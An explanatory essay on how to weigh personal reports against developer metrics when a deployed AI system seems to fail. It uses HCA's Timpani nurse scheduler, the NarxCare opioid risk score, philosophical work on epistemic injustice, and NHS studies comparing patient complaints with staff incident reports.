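# Whose testimony counts when a deployed AI system is judged to be failing

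## What metrics and personal reports each reveal about an AI system

An AI system's developer, the organisation that builds it, judges it mostly by measurements such as scores on test cases, comparisons between versions and figures from daily use. People who encounter the system in practice know it from experience. A nurse works a shift that a scheduling program left short-staffed, or a patient goes home with instructions that make no sense. A report is an account that an AI system malfunctioned or did harm, given first-hand or on someone else's behalf, and the person who gives it is a reporter. A report that also asks for an answer or a remedy is a complaint. Reports sometimes conflict with the developer's metrics, and a manager, regulator or arbitrator then has to decide how much weight to give each.

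### The dispute over Timpani

One such dispute is still open at HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States. HCA schedules nurses with Timpani, which it describes as an in-house product, developed with the data company Palantir, that applies rules-based logic to a large set of inputs. HCA is therefore both the tool's developer and its deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. It introduced Timpani in 2023 and now runs it at about 130 of its 190 hospitals.

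In October 2026, nurses from several HCA hospitals told Wired that Timpani routinely schedules too few nurses for a shift, or too few experienced ones. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), includes the account of Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader. She said she had asked for 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months and received a different shift more than half the time. On some recent shifts, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she delayed care for the sickest patients while guiding those colleagues through milder cases.

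HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. Its spokesperson, Harlow Sumerford, rejected the claim that the tool "is designed to reduce staffing at the expense of patient care" and said HCA keeps using nurses' feedback to improve it. Michael Schlosser, the executive in charge of HCA's AI work, had written in July that Timpani drastically cut the hours managers spend scheduling, reduced the use of costly contract nurses and improved retention.

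HCA and its nurses even disagree about who decides schedules. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules, but that problem shifts now go to a central team in Nashville, which reviews appeals without talking to the nurse. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) made much the same complaint in April. HCA's account and the nurses' could both be accurate if the nursing leaders HCA refers to work in Nashville. A union of about 500 nurses at one HCA centre has filed a grievance that will probably go to arbitration. Angelique Russell, a former HCA data science manager, is suing the company, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani and that it routinely deleted data an auditor would need. HCA had not yet responded in court when Wired published. WGCU's *Protest targets Palantir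 software at HCA hospitals* (2026) reports that nurses protested in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

The published figures conflict less than the people's accounts do. HCA Healthcare said in *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) that nurses who asked not to work on a given day got it off 98% of the time, and its more recent figure is about 99%. Retzloff was counting requests for particular shifts, so her figure and HCA's can both be right.

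An account from Lee Barker, an HCA nurse in Missouri, is harder to reconcile with the company's figure. Barker said that within a year of Timpani's arrival, essentially every nurse at the facility had had to work on a requested day off. But HCA's rate is per requested day, whereas Barker was describing the share of nurses who lost at least one. Suppose a nurse requests 100 days off in a year and each has an independent 1% chance of refusal. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a 2% refusal rate, it is 87%. For essentially every nurse to lose a day, nurses would have to request more days than that, or Barker's hospital would need a higher refusal rate, which is consistent with a low average over 130 hospitals.

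### What developers count, and who chooses

Developer metrics come in three main kinds.

An offline evaluation tests an AI system on a fixed set of cases, outside real use. If a model predicts whether patients have a condition, the tester compares its predictions with the known answers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases.

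When an AI system writes text, people usually have to do some of the grading. HCA had nurses grade a tool that drafts the notes one nurse hands to the next at a change of shift. In *AI at Scale* (2026), an interview by the health policy organisation KFF, Schlosser described how, over dozens of rounds, nurses read drafts from mock handoffs based on real but de-identified patient data and listed everything wrong with them. HCA then tried the tool in eight hospitals and received about 7,000 comments on how nurses wanted the information organised, so the offline testing had evidently left a good deal unsettled. A fixed set of test cases also becomes outdated. Schlosser gives the example of a new pandemic, which would bring in patients unlike any in the data used to build the model.

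In an A/B test, a developer gives some users a new version and others the old one, ideally at random, and compares an outcome chosen beforehand. If assignment is random, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version. But the result is usually an average, which can improve while some users do worse. Suppose the old version makes errors for 5% of users in every group. The new one makes errors for 3.4% of most users but for 15% of a group that makes up a twentieth of the total. The overall error rate falls to about 4%, and the developer ships a version that triples the error rate for that group. HCA introduced Timpani in waves, which would allow a comparison between hospitals that had the tool and hospitals still waiting for it. This would be an A/B test only if HCA had chosen the order of the hospitals at random.

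Usage monitoring covers what the developer can log once a system is live, such as how many people use it, how fast they work and how often they override it. HCA, for example, tracks adoption of its AI note-taking tool, which is 81% among emergency room doctors. It also tracks the share of notes that doctors sign within 24 hours, which rose from roughly 67% to almost 90%.

Logs record what people did but rarely why. Schlosser told KFF that managers kept editing Timpani's schedules to look more like the ones they would have built themselves. He called this a "cautionary tale" about change management and said HCA had underestimated how much scheduling depended on personal relationships between nurse leaders and their teams. He may well be right, but the log would also be full of edits if managers were repairing bad schedules, so someone has to ask them why they made the changes. If local managers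 have since lost the power to edit, as the nurses say, the number of local edits will fall whether or not the schedules got any better.

The developer, or managers at the deployer, generally choose what to count. Schlosser said that scores such as F1 are only "a small piece of the story" and that HCA mainly tracks whether a tool improves clinical outcomes, efficiency or cost. That is sensible, but it leaves open whose problem the tool should solve. In Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*, HCA's chief analytics officer said nursing leaders had named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge, which helps explain why managers' hours feature so heavily in the results.

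HCA also consulted bedside nurses, who asked for a better mix of experience on each unit. Schlosser now says that over 98% of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences". But a schedule covers many shifts, so depending on HCA's definition, one could count toward that figure and still contain a shift like Retzloff's.

Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, another US health system, object to the choice of metric. KVIA's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026) reports that, according to seven current and former advice-line nurses, managers criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call. A long call might mean a slow nurse or a complicated patient, and call length alone doesn't show which.

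### What a report adds, and what it lacks

In Retzloff's account of the critical care shift with four junior colleagues, sick patients waited because she was busy teaching. A staffing database might hold the roster for that night, but it would not show that patients waited or why.

Reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. Rayus Radiology, an imaging chain, began receiving complaints in 2026 about a different scheduling tool built on Palantir software. Internal documents that Wired saw describe cases in which the software linked requests to the wrong patient's profile or made up personal details about patients. Rayus says the broad characterisations do not fairly reflect its processes and safeguards. A front-desk clerk can notice such a failure even if no tester anticipated it and included it in an evaluation.

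Most reports lack a denominator, the total number of cases. Retzloff supplied one, her 50 requests, but her other remark to Wired, "Everyone complains all the time", is more typical. Thirty complaints about short shifts suggest a far more common problem if they come from 60 shifts than if they come from 60,000, and people seldom file a report to say that a shift went fine. Reports also tend to lack a comparison with what would have happened under the old method, and the person reporting can often only guess at the cause.

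A study from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has the same limits. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, argue that technical benchmarks are not enough to judge these tools, because the tools also change how nurses work and who holds power over them. Their evidence comes from focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop of about 60, all members of National Nurses United, the union campaigning against Timpani. According to a Chinese news brief, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), participants described six shifts in a row and an intensive care unit left badly short of staff. Wells and Park concede that they cannot say how common such experiences are. HCA objected that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure the tool's performance. HCA is right about frequency, and Wells and Park agree, but the objection has no bearing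 on whether that intensive care unit was short of staff.

HCA depends on reports as well. Schlosser told KFF that for tools built on large language models "we do have to rely on the people", and the handoff tool has a button that nurses press when they see an error or a material omission. HCA's main safety evidence for that tool is an 80% drop in handoff-related safety event reports, which is a metric made out of reports. Fewer mishaps would produce such a drop, and so would nurses filing less often. (Surveys of nurses are one way to tell these apart.)

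### Who is in a position to see what

Patients see what happens to them across a whole course of care, including after they leave the hospital, when its data may stop. They know whether they understood an explanation and whether the pain came back. But they can't easily see the software. For example, a patient whose nurse arrives late can't know that an algorithm drew up the rota.

Frontline workers such as nurses work where a system's output takes effect, so they see many cases and can check the output against the patient's condition. In a 2024 protest statement quoted by 404 Media, the nurses' union listed signs that algorithms often miss, including the smell of a patient's breath and a change in demeanour. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story carried by IBJ, describes a nurse named Hart who worried that the standard protocol would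 overload a patient's kidneys with fluid. His supervisor told him to follow it anyway, and the patient got a slower infusion only after a physician stepped in. Like executives who have a reason to defend a tool they championed, frontline workers also have interests of their own. A nurse who dislikes her shifts, for example, has a reason to blame the scheduling tool.

Marginalised users are people whom designers and institutions tend to overlook, for instance because of their language, disability, race or poverty. They can observe failures that mostly affect people like them, which is where an average is least informative, as in the A/B example above. Wells and Park open with an older man who throws a shoe at a screen because the AI nurse cannot understand his accent. He is part of a fictional composite drawn from nurses' experiences, so he illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how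 often it occurs. The groups also overlap, since he is a patient as well and a nurse can have an accent too.

### Three judgements that people run together

The statement "Timpani is unsafe" could mean that something went wrong for a particular person, that Timpani, an AI system, caused it, or that the system as a whole is failing. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A personal report is about one event, so HCA could check Retzloff's by looking up who was on duty with her and what happened to her patients. A high average success rate wouldn't show that she was wrong, because a 98% rate still means 2% of cases failed, and hers could be among them.

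Whether the AI caused a short-staffed shift depends on what would have happened without it. A shift can be short-staffed because two nurses called in sick, the hospital employs too few people, or a manager approved a poor draft schedule. Another possible cause is that someone at headquarters set a low staffing target and the software followed it correctly. In that case the patient waits just as long, but a search for bugs would find nothing, and the remedy is to change the target.

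Judging whether the system as a whole is failing requires a rate and something to compare it with. For Timpani, the obvious comparison is the share of understaffed shifts at each hospital before and after its arrival. Barker made a rough comparison from memory, saying that being scheduled on a requested day off was previously unheard of at the facility. If Russell's allegation about deleted data is true, a proper comparison may no longer be possible.

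Nurses and HCA are often answering different questions when they argue about Timpani. Nurses describe bad shifts and conclude that the tool is failing everywhere, while HCA cites company-wide figures, which don't explain those shifts.

### The stages a report passes through

There are eight stages between a bad shift and a change in the software, and a report can be lost at any of them. The reporting channel is the route from receiving a report to answering it, but the first losses occur before anyone reaches that channel.

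| Stage | What has to happen | One way to lose the report |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees that something is wrong | The patient never learns what good care would have looked like |
| Attributing | That person connects the problem with the AI system | The nurse blames her manager |
| Speaking | The person tells someone who could act | She expects retaliation, or no result |
| Recording | The recipient writes down what she said | The form has no field for it |
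| Weighing | An assessor decides how far to believe it | The assessor dismisses it, perhaps out of prejudice (testimonial injustice) |
| Combining | An analyst sets it beside similar reports | Each hospital sees one odd case |
| Acting | Someone with authority changes something | Nobody owns the problem |
| Answering | The organisation tells the reporter what it did | She hears nothing and does not report again |

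The losses compound. If 80% of reports got through each stage, about 17% (0.8^8) would get through all eight. The real rates surely vary by stage.

Several of the nurses' grievances against HCA concern the late stages. They say the Nashville team decides appeals without speaking to them, which is a failure to answer. No one publicly combined accounts from several hospitals until a magazine did. Losses at the early stages are harder to detect. HCA can count the appeals it turned down, but it has no comparable count of nurses who stopped appealing or patients who never knew Timpani existed.

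## When disbelieving a report is an injustice

When a nurse says a scheduling tool left her unit short-staffed, or a patient says her risk score is wrong, someone has to decide how far to believe her. Doubt is often reasonable, but it can also wrong the speaker. Philosophers have tried for almost twenty years to say when it does, and most start from Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*.

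### Fricker's account

Fricker's subject is "a wrong done to someone specifically in their capacity as a knower". The form most relevant to reports is testimonial injustice. A hearer can rarely check everything a speaker tells him, so he relies partly on stereotypes, which are generalisations about what people of a given type are like. Fricker considers this normal and often useful. A stereotype becomes a prejudice when the hearer keeps it despite the evidence, typically because he is emotionally invested in it. An identity prejudice is a prejudice about people as members of a social group, such as women or immigrants. If an identity prejudice leads the hearer to believe the speaker less than her evidence and reliability warrant, this credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice.

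This definition excludes many ordinary errors. Suppose a staffing database wrongly shows a full roster, so a manager rejects a nurse's report of an understaffed shift. The manager believes the nurse less than she deserves, but the mistake doesn't come from prejudice. The definition also excludes warranted doubt, because a speaker who is believed as much as she deserves has no credibility deficit.

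Fricker thinks testimonial injustice is worse than a mistake because of how the hearer treats the speaker. A doctor can observe a patient's limp, much as he would read a thermometer, or he can learn from what she tells him. A prejudiced hearer still collects data from the speaker but no longer accepts her as an informant, which Fricker calls epistemic objectification. A hospital comes close to this when it logs every time a nurse overrides an algorithm but never asks her why.

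Della Croce (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*, sets out the harms that Fricker distinguishes. Disbelief insults the speaker's standing as a reasoning person and reinforces the stereotype behind it. She may also lose confidence in her own judgement and suffer practical harm, such as poor treatment. The hearer need not intend any of this. Della Croce compares a doctor who has never examined his own stereotypes to one who carelessly exposes a patient to a risk.

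Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a person can't make sense of her own experience because society lacks the concept she needs, and lacks it because people like her have had little say in forming shared concepts. Fricker's examples include sexual harassment and postpartum depression, which women experienced before either had a name. She holds that no individual commits this kind of injustice. It can harm a person before anyone judges her account, since neither she nor her hearer can say quite what is wrong. A victim of testimonial injustice, by contrast, may describe something clearly and still not be believed.

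### Why clinicians disbelieve ill people

Fricker wrote mainly about prejudice over race and sex. Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that chronically ill people also face identity prejudices because of their illness. Common stereotypes portray ill people as confused, too anxious to think straight, or so absorbed in their illness that they can't describe it accurately (the "moaner" or the "drama queen"). These stereotypes can persist even when a patient is lucid, because a clinician can always conclude that she is just having a good day.

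Kidd and Carel object to the inference that a patient who knows less than a doctor about a drug is a poor witness in general. They don't claim that ill people are always reliable. Dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries impair judgement, and many patients understand parts of their disease less well than their doctors do. Kidd and Carel also report doctors' view that patients offer irrelevant information and make odd remarks.

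Kidd and Carel's most concrete evidence is a 1984 study of 74 office visits. Doctors let patients finish their opening statement in only 17 of the visits, and interrupted after 18 seconds on average. Kidd and Carel infer that doctors presume patients have little useful to say. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if the doctors were short of time and interrupted everyone alike. Kidd and Carel also list time pressure, shift work and standardised protocols among the causes of the problem. If those are the main causes, a search for a prejudiced hearer will often fail.

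### Injustice without a prejudiced hearer

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes how an official can disbelieve people unjustly without ill will in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012). Institutions judge credibility by markers such as education or standard grammar. If a society has unfairly denied some groups the schooling that produces those markers, an official who applies them consistently will still believe those groups less than he should. Anderson adds that people who deal with one another every day come to see the world alike, so a group with little contact with decision-makers starts at a disadvantage. The institution has to change its rules or the mix of people who apply them, because more self-scrutiny by the official won't fix either problem.

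Reporting channels for AI systems could easily work this way. A form might ask for the software's name, its version and a screenshot, and an assessor might take complete forms more seriously. A nurse with access to the system could fill it in, but a discharged patient couldn't, so the assessor would treat the patient's report as weak whoever she is.

The philosopher Kristie Dotson describes two ways speakers are silenced. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything, so her words have no effect. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her account to what she expects the audience to be able to take in. Dotson's conditions for smothering are that the full account would be risky to give, that the audience has shown it can't take it in, and that this failing comes from harmful ignorance. A nurse might write "staffing was tight" and leave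 out the scheduling tool because her managers attribute complaints about it to resistance to change. An assessor reading her remark would have no way to tell what she had left out.

Dotson also introduced contributory injustice, which occurs when a marginalised group has developed concepts for its own experience but people with more power keep using worse ones. Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, gives the example of long COVID. Patients catalogued their persistent symptoms and named the condition while many doctors still used a framework that ruled it out. Unlike in hermeneutical injustice, the words were available, but these doctors didn't use them.

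Hardalupas argues that AI makes contributory injustice worse through "epistemic calcification". Developers must set categories and labels when they build a system, and once a hospital has organised its work around the system, changing those categories becomes expensive. One of her cases is an algorithm that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because providers spend less on Black patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting for this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

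The case supports part of her argument, because patients had no way to contest the idea that cost measures need. But researchers found the fault by comparing scores with health records, and no single patient could have seen it, since each knew only their own care. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut the measured bias by 84%, so the categories were easier to change than "calcification" suggests, at least once someone with access to the data had found the fault. Hardalupas replies that some bias remained and that patients still had no say in what the algorithm was for.

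### NarxCare and the patient's account

NarxCare, a US opioid risk tool, raises most of these problems at once. States keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and the company Bamboo Health turns the records into scores that doctors and pharmacists see. Narx Scores rank a patient's use of narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against other patients in the state. A statistical model with ten inputs produces a separate Overdose Risk Score, from 000 to 999, which compares the patient's prescriptions with those of people who died of an accidental overdose. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*, more than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers use the platform.

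Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain, was at an Indiana hospital in August 2022, before a hip replacement. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, she recalls telling a nurse practitioner that she was in severe pain. He answered, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." If she remembers correctly, he treated her account of her pain as irrelevant, without accusing her of lying.

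*Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) offers an explanation of how this happens, using the case of Kathryn, a patient whose story appeared in Wired. Kathryn took opioids for the pain of endometriosis. A hospital discharged her while she was still unwell and her gynaecologist stopped treating her, both because of a high risk score that nobody had told her about. She later worked out that strong medicines for her sick pets had probably raised the score, but she found no way to clear her record.

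Pozzi argues that NarxCare meets three conditions for hermeneutical injustice:

- The score has an authority it hasn't earned. Medicine has a definition of addiction, but in practice a high score now settles who is at risk, and neither doctor nor patient can correct it.
- Doctor and patient stop understanding each other. In interviews about prescription databases, one doctor described keeping the report secret from patients, and another described leaving the room to fetch it and then confronting them.
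- The cost falls mostly on people whom others already tend to doubt, including women in pain, patients of colour and people with complicated illnesses.

She calls the combined effect "automated hermeneutical appropriation", meaning that software determines what a concept means in the clinic without human oversight. She considers doctors partly victims too, because those who prescribe despite a high score risk a reputation for overprescribing and, at worst, losing their licences.

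Some of Pozzi's facts are in dispute. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, she writes that the score uses criminal history, sexual trauma and method of payment. Bamboo Health says that NarxCare has never contained data on criminal history or sexual assault, and that its analytics leave out payment method. If that is right, her argument that women score higher because they report more abuse fails. Her description of a self-adjusting black box is also out of date. In September 2023, after her paper came out, the company released documentation showing that the overdose model is a basic logistic regression. But the documented inputs include the number of prescribers and pharmacies, so her point about patients with several specialists still holds.

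It's less clear that Kathryn suffered a *hermeneutical* injustice. On the day of her discharge she couldn't make sense of what was happening, but she lacked a fact that someone could have told her. Later she understood the problem and could explain it, but that made no difference. This sounds closer to Anderson's institutional failure. Bamboo Health advises patients to ask their state's administrator to correct wrong data, but a record of the pets' medicine could be accurate. In that case the error would lie in how the score is calculated from the record, and correcting the data wouldn't fix it.

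Bamboo Health also says that NarxCare should aid medical decisions and that nobody should deny a patient medication because of it alone. HCA similarly says of Timpani that nursing leaders make the final decisions. In Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023), Bamboo Health claims that NarxCare is exempt from regulation because it makes no clinical recommendations. But McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found that NarxCare's user guides recommend specific actions for particular ranges of the overdose score, although its marketing materials present the score as a way to raise awareness.

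### Whom the scores flag wrongly

Whether clinicians are wrong to trust a risk score over a patient's word depends partly on how accurate the score is. Gerald Cochran and his team tested the Narx Score for narcotics on 1,523 people picking up opioid prescriptions at pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana. CTN Library's *Validation of a Community Pharmacy-based Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Risk Screening Tool* describes how the team compared each person's score with the result of a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use.

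The score and the questionnaire agreed for about 69% of participants. The score flagged 17.2% whom the questionnaire rated as low risk and missed 13.4% whom the questionnaire rated as moderate or high risk. It correctly flagged 32.3%, so about 35% of its flags were false alarms (17.2 / 49.5). Disability roughly tripled the odds of a false alarm, and the people wrongly flagged also reported worse health and more severe pain.

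Cochran's team nevertheless reported an accuracy of 86.5%. They counted the false alarms as useful results, reasoning that those patients might need help with unmanaged pain. That is fair if a flag starts a conversation about pain, but if it leads to a refusal, as in Amirault's account, the same patients lose pain relief. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022) leaves out the false alarms, though it advises clinicians to treat a high score as a reason to look further.

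The questionnaire that served as the gold standard consists of patients' own answers about their drug use. Cochran's team could establish whom the score flags wrongly only because they took patients' word for it. (Patients presumably have less reason to shade their answers in a research survey than when they are asking for a prescription.)

Evidence for the Overdose Risk Score is thinner. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies, all on small groups of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. Nobody had published an analysis by subgroup or tested how the score affects patients' health. The Veterans Health Administration, by contrast, tested its own opioid risk tool, STORM, on more than 1.1 million patients and ran randomised evaluations of its effects. Its developers also found that STORM predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white. No one has published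 the same comparison for NarxCare, so this finding isn't a reason to prefer NarxCare to STORM.

Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the overdose model from Bamboo Health's documentation and ran it on California prescription records and on insurance claims. Precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome, was between 0.01 and 0.32, compared with 0.75 in the company's documentation. The comparison is rough because Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths, whereas Wang and colleagues had to use treatment for opioid addiction or diagnosis codes. They claim only that outsiders can't reproduce NarxCare's performance from what the company has published, not that its scores are wrong.

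Low precision is also to be expected when an outcome is rare. In the California data, about 1% of patients had the outcome. Among 10,000 such patients, a model that flags 70% of the 100 who have the outcome and 10% of the 9,900 who don't would flag 70 people correctly and 990 wrongly. A flagged patient would then have about a 7% chance of having the outcome. A clinician who treats the flag as proof that the patient is hiding something would be wrong most of the time, even with a model that sounds fairly good.

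### When a discount might be fair

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that critics of medical AI are too quick to infer injustice when clinicians give a patient's word less weight. He agrees that epistemic injustice probably occurs in medicine. But testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense requires prejudice, which critics tend to presume rather than demonstrate. There is better evidence for automation bias, the habit of trusting automated output too much. A doctor who would trust an automated score over anyone's word has that habit and may be practising bad medicine, but he need not be prejudiced against the patient.

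It can also be right to give a report less weight. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when she is believed less than she deserves, so a critic has to establish how much belief she deserves before calling anything a deficit. Hummel draws here on two other philosophers, David Coady and Morten Fibieger Byskov. Coady argued in 2010 that two kinds of epistemic injustice can conflict. If a society has unjustly kept a group ignorant about some question, the group's members are more likely to be wrong about it, and it may be just as well that others give them little credence on it. The injustice in that case is that they were kept ignorant. Byskov argued in 2021 that a person must have relevant knowledge to suffer an epistemic injustice. Airline passengers care a great deal about a safe flight, but a pilot who ignores their views on how to fly doesn't wrong them.

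Hummel then considers an AI system that is better than patients and doctors at judging, for example, the risk of addiction. Deferring to it would resemble deferring to a good laboratory test. Either the patient lacks relevant knowledge on that question, so there is no injustice, or there is some injustice that better care might outweigh. People can also give human judgement more authority than it deserves, and patients would get worse treatment as a result. NarxCare's weak record doesn't refute this argument, because a better system could be developed.

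In *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023) accept that clinicians across medicine sometimes discount what patients say because of race or gender, and that this is wrong. They dispute that psychiatrists commonly do it because of a psychiatric diagnosis, which, unlike race, can bear on reliability. They argue that critics rely on a handful of striking cases without showing that they are typical, and that some of those cases look like understandable mistakes. In one, a woman with psychosis feared that her partner would leave her, and her clinicians mistook the fear for a delusion. Kious and colleagues ask whether that was a moral wrong or just an error.

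They also think a clinician sometimes has a duty to doubt. Their example is a depressed patient who denies a recent suicide attempt but has a nearly toxic level of acetaminophen in his blood and marks around his neck. They point out that a psychiatrist's belief develops over time. If a newly admitted patient claims to be Elon Musk's son, the staff will doubt him at first, but they'll interview him again, call his relatives and check his records.

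Byrne (2020), in *Striking the balance with epistemic injustice in healthcare*, warns against reading prejudice into other people's caution. Researchers had treated family doctors' reluctance to diagnose chronic fatigue syndrome as a sign of negative stereotyping. Byrne notes that the condition has no agreed test, that doctors diagnose it by ruling out alternatives, and that some may honestly doubt whether the label helps. She argues that assuming the worst of these doctors would itself be a form of stereotyping. She doesn't deny that patients with the condition face stereotypes, but she thinks the doctors' remarks don't establish it.

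### What survives the objections

Hummel's demand for evidence of prejudice is an effective objection to accusations aimed at individuals. It is a weaker objection to Anderson's account, which doesn't require a prejudiced hearer. Hummel fairly says that such accounts also need evidence for whatever they cite instead of prejudice. But that evidence may be easier to get, because an auditor can examine a form, a rule or a score's error rates without guessing at anyone's attitudes.

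Hummel concludes that NarxCare does involve epistemic injustice, because it overrides people whose knowledge is relevant given how inaccurate its scores are. He doesn't show that any clinician acted from prejudice. So either his conclusion goes beyond his evidence, or he too accepts that a badly validated system can wrong people in this way without a prejudiced hearer. The second reading seems more sensible.

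Byskov's example should be applied carefully, because a passenger who can't fly the plane can still tell the crew that there is smoke in row 30. Coady addresses the tension he describes by separating the claims a group gets wrong from those that others wrongly disbelieve. Reports about AI systems need to be separated in the same way, into claims about the event, its cause and the system's overall record.

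Kious and colleagues' defence of psychiatry also describes what fair doubt requires. Giving a report less weight can be reasonable at first, but it stays reasonable only if someone goes on to check. Their Elon Musk patient gets repeated interviews, phone calls and a search of the records, whereas Amirault says she got one sentence.

Other psychiatrists and philosophers have replied to Kious and colleagues. Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, argues that giving people the belief they merit is already part of good practice, so it can't compete with good practice. Ian Kidd, writing for the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project (2023), points out that patients still say nobody listens, despite the clinical standards that supposedly prevent this. Patients' accounts don't show how often clinicians are at fault, because a patient can feel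 unheard by a doctor who listened and disagreed. Complaint records and the wording of doctors' notes could provide firmer evidence.

Hummel admits a circularity here, because insisting on a standard of evidence could itself be an epistemic injustice. If the people who set the standard recognise only test results, a patient with fibromyalgia can't meet it, since her pain persists while the usual tests show nothing. Hummel sees no way to do without evidence, so he wants people to widen what they count as evidence and to treat current standards as provisional. In disputes about deployed systems, it also makes sense to ask for more evidence from whoever holds the data, because a patient can't obtain a score's error rates for people like her and a nurse can't pull the rosters of other hospitals.

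### Four questions to ask of any discount

An assessor inclined to give a report less weight can ask four questions about that decision. The questions work best on one claim at a time, because most reports contain several.

1. Does the reporter have relevant knowledge of this claim?
2. Does the discount rest on evidence about reliability?
3. Would the assessor believe the same words from someone else?
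4. Could contrary evidence change the verdict?

*Relevant knowledge* covers Byskov's and Coady's objections. If Amber Retzloff, the Florida critical care nurse, gave an opinion on how often HCA's other hospitals have bad shifts, HCA could fairly set it aside without doubting her account of shifts at her own hospital.

*Evidence about reliability* has to concern the claim in dispute. An overdose score, however accurate, predicts only overdose, so it gives no reason to disbelieve a patient who says she is in severe pain, though it might be a reason to choose a different drug. Hummel accepts this limit on the deference he has in mind, since he expects AI's authority to cover only specific, narrow tasks. A motive to exaggerate is also some evidence. Retzloff is a union leader in a dispute with her employer, which is a good reason to check the roster, but not to reject her account without checking.

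An assessor can detect identity prejudice by asking whether he would believe the same words from someone else. He might imagine the report coming from a senior physician, or hand it to a colleague with the name and job title removed. If he would believe the physician and has no evidence that the physician is better placed to know, giving the actual reporter less credence is probably a testimonial injustice. If he would disbelieve anyone who contradicted the software, he may have automation bias or be following a bad rule. The reporter still suffers a credibility deficit if her evidence deserved more credence, but then the rule or the reliance on the software needs fixing. For a single report, the assessor's answer is always partly a guess.

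*Contrary evidence* matters even when the doubt was reasonable at the start. Kathryn had an innocent explanation for her score but, according to Pozzi, nowhere to take it. An assessor can guard against ignoring such evidence by writing down, when he first discounts a report, what would change his mind. If he can't name anything, he has stopped weighing the report. For Retzloff's shift, it might be a roster showing four junior colleagues.

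## What hospital complaint systems show about who is heard

An assessor who asks those four questions can still judge only the reports that reach him, in the form his organisation passes them on. Hospitals have run complaint channels for ordinary care for decades, and research on these channels shows where accounts get lost. The studies concern care by people rather than software, and many come from England's National Health Service (NHS).

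### Two records of the same hospital

A large hospital usually keeps two records of what goes wrong. Staff file incident reports, short forms about events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Patients and families write complaints, which a different department answers. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, compared the two records at a London teaching hospital with five main sites. They took the 5,265 complaints from April 2014 to March 2019, searched 81,077 staff reports for the same patients, and read the texts to see which described the same event.

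Patients and staff both reported the same 446 events, which appeared in 7.6% of the complaints and 0.6% of the staff reports. For another 363 complaints, staff had filed a report about the complainant during the same period of care, but about something else. So when there was both a complaint and a staff report for the same period of care, they shared an event only about half the time (402 of 765 complaints).

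Staff reports and patient complaints often cover different events, so the 0.6% doesn't mean that patients overlooked nearly everything staff saw. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined 5.9 million staff reports from English hospitals and found that 70% described no harm. A patient can't complain about a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught before it reached her. Many complaints are about rudeness or waiting, which staff would rarely report as safety incidents.

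The hospital was 5.8 times as likely to class events that appeared in both records as Serious Incidents, the NHS label for events that need a heightened response. Staff had filed 123 of the 446 reports only because a patient raised a concern, so without those concerns the overlap would have been even smaller.

Patients described more harm than staff did in 60% of the events that both reported. Of the 78 events that patients said had caused major harm or death, staff recorded 69% as a near miss, low harm or no harm. Whenever staff recorded major harm or death, the patient did too. Timing probably accounts for some of the gap, because staff report soon after the event, while a patient may write months later, when she knows, for example, that a delayed scan let her cancer progress. Some of the gap also comes from disagreement about causes, as staff tended to treat a surgical complication as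 an inherent risk, while the patient blamed the surgeon.

Complaints also described 582 other errors or omissions around the shared events that staff had not reported, while staff reported 127 that complaints did not mention. Patients said that almost a quarter of the 582 had contributed to significant harm. Among them were missed warnings that an incident form has no obvious place for, such as "his screams of pain were ignored". Van Dael and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours the patients. They counted everything within the period that the complaint covered, and a letter about six months of care can describe many events.

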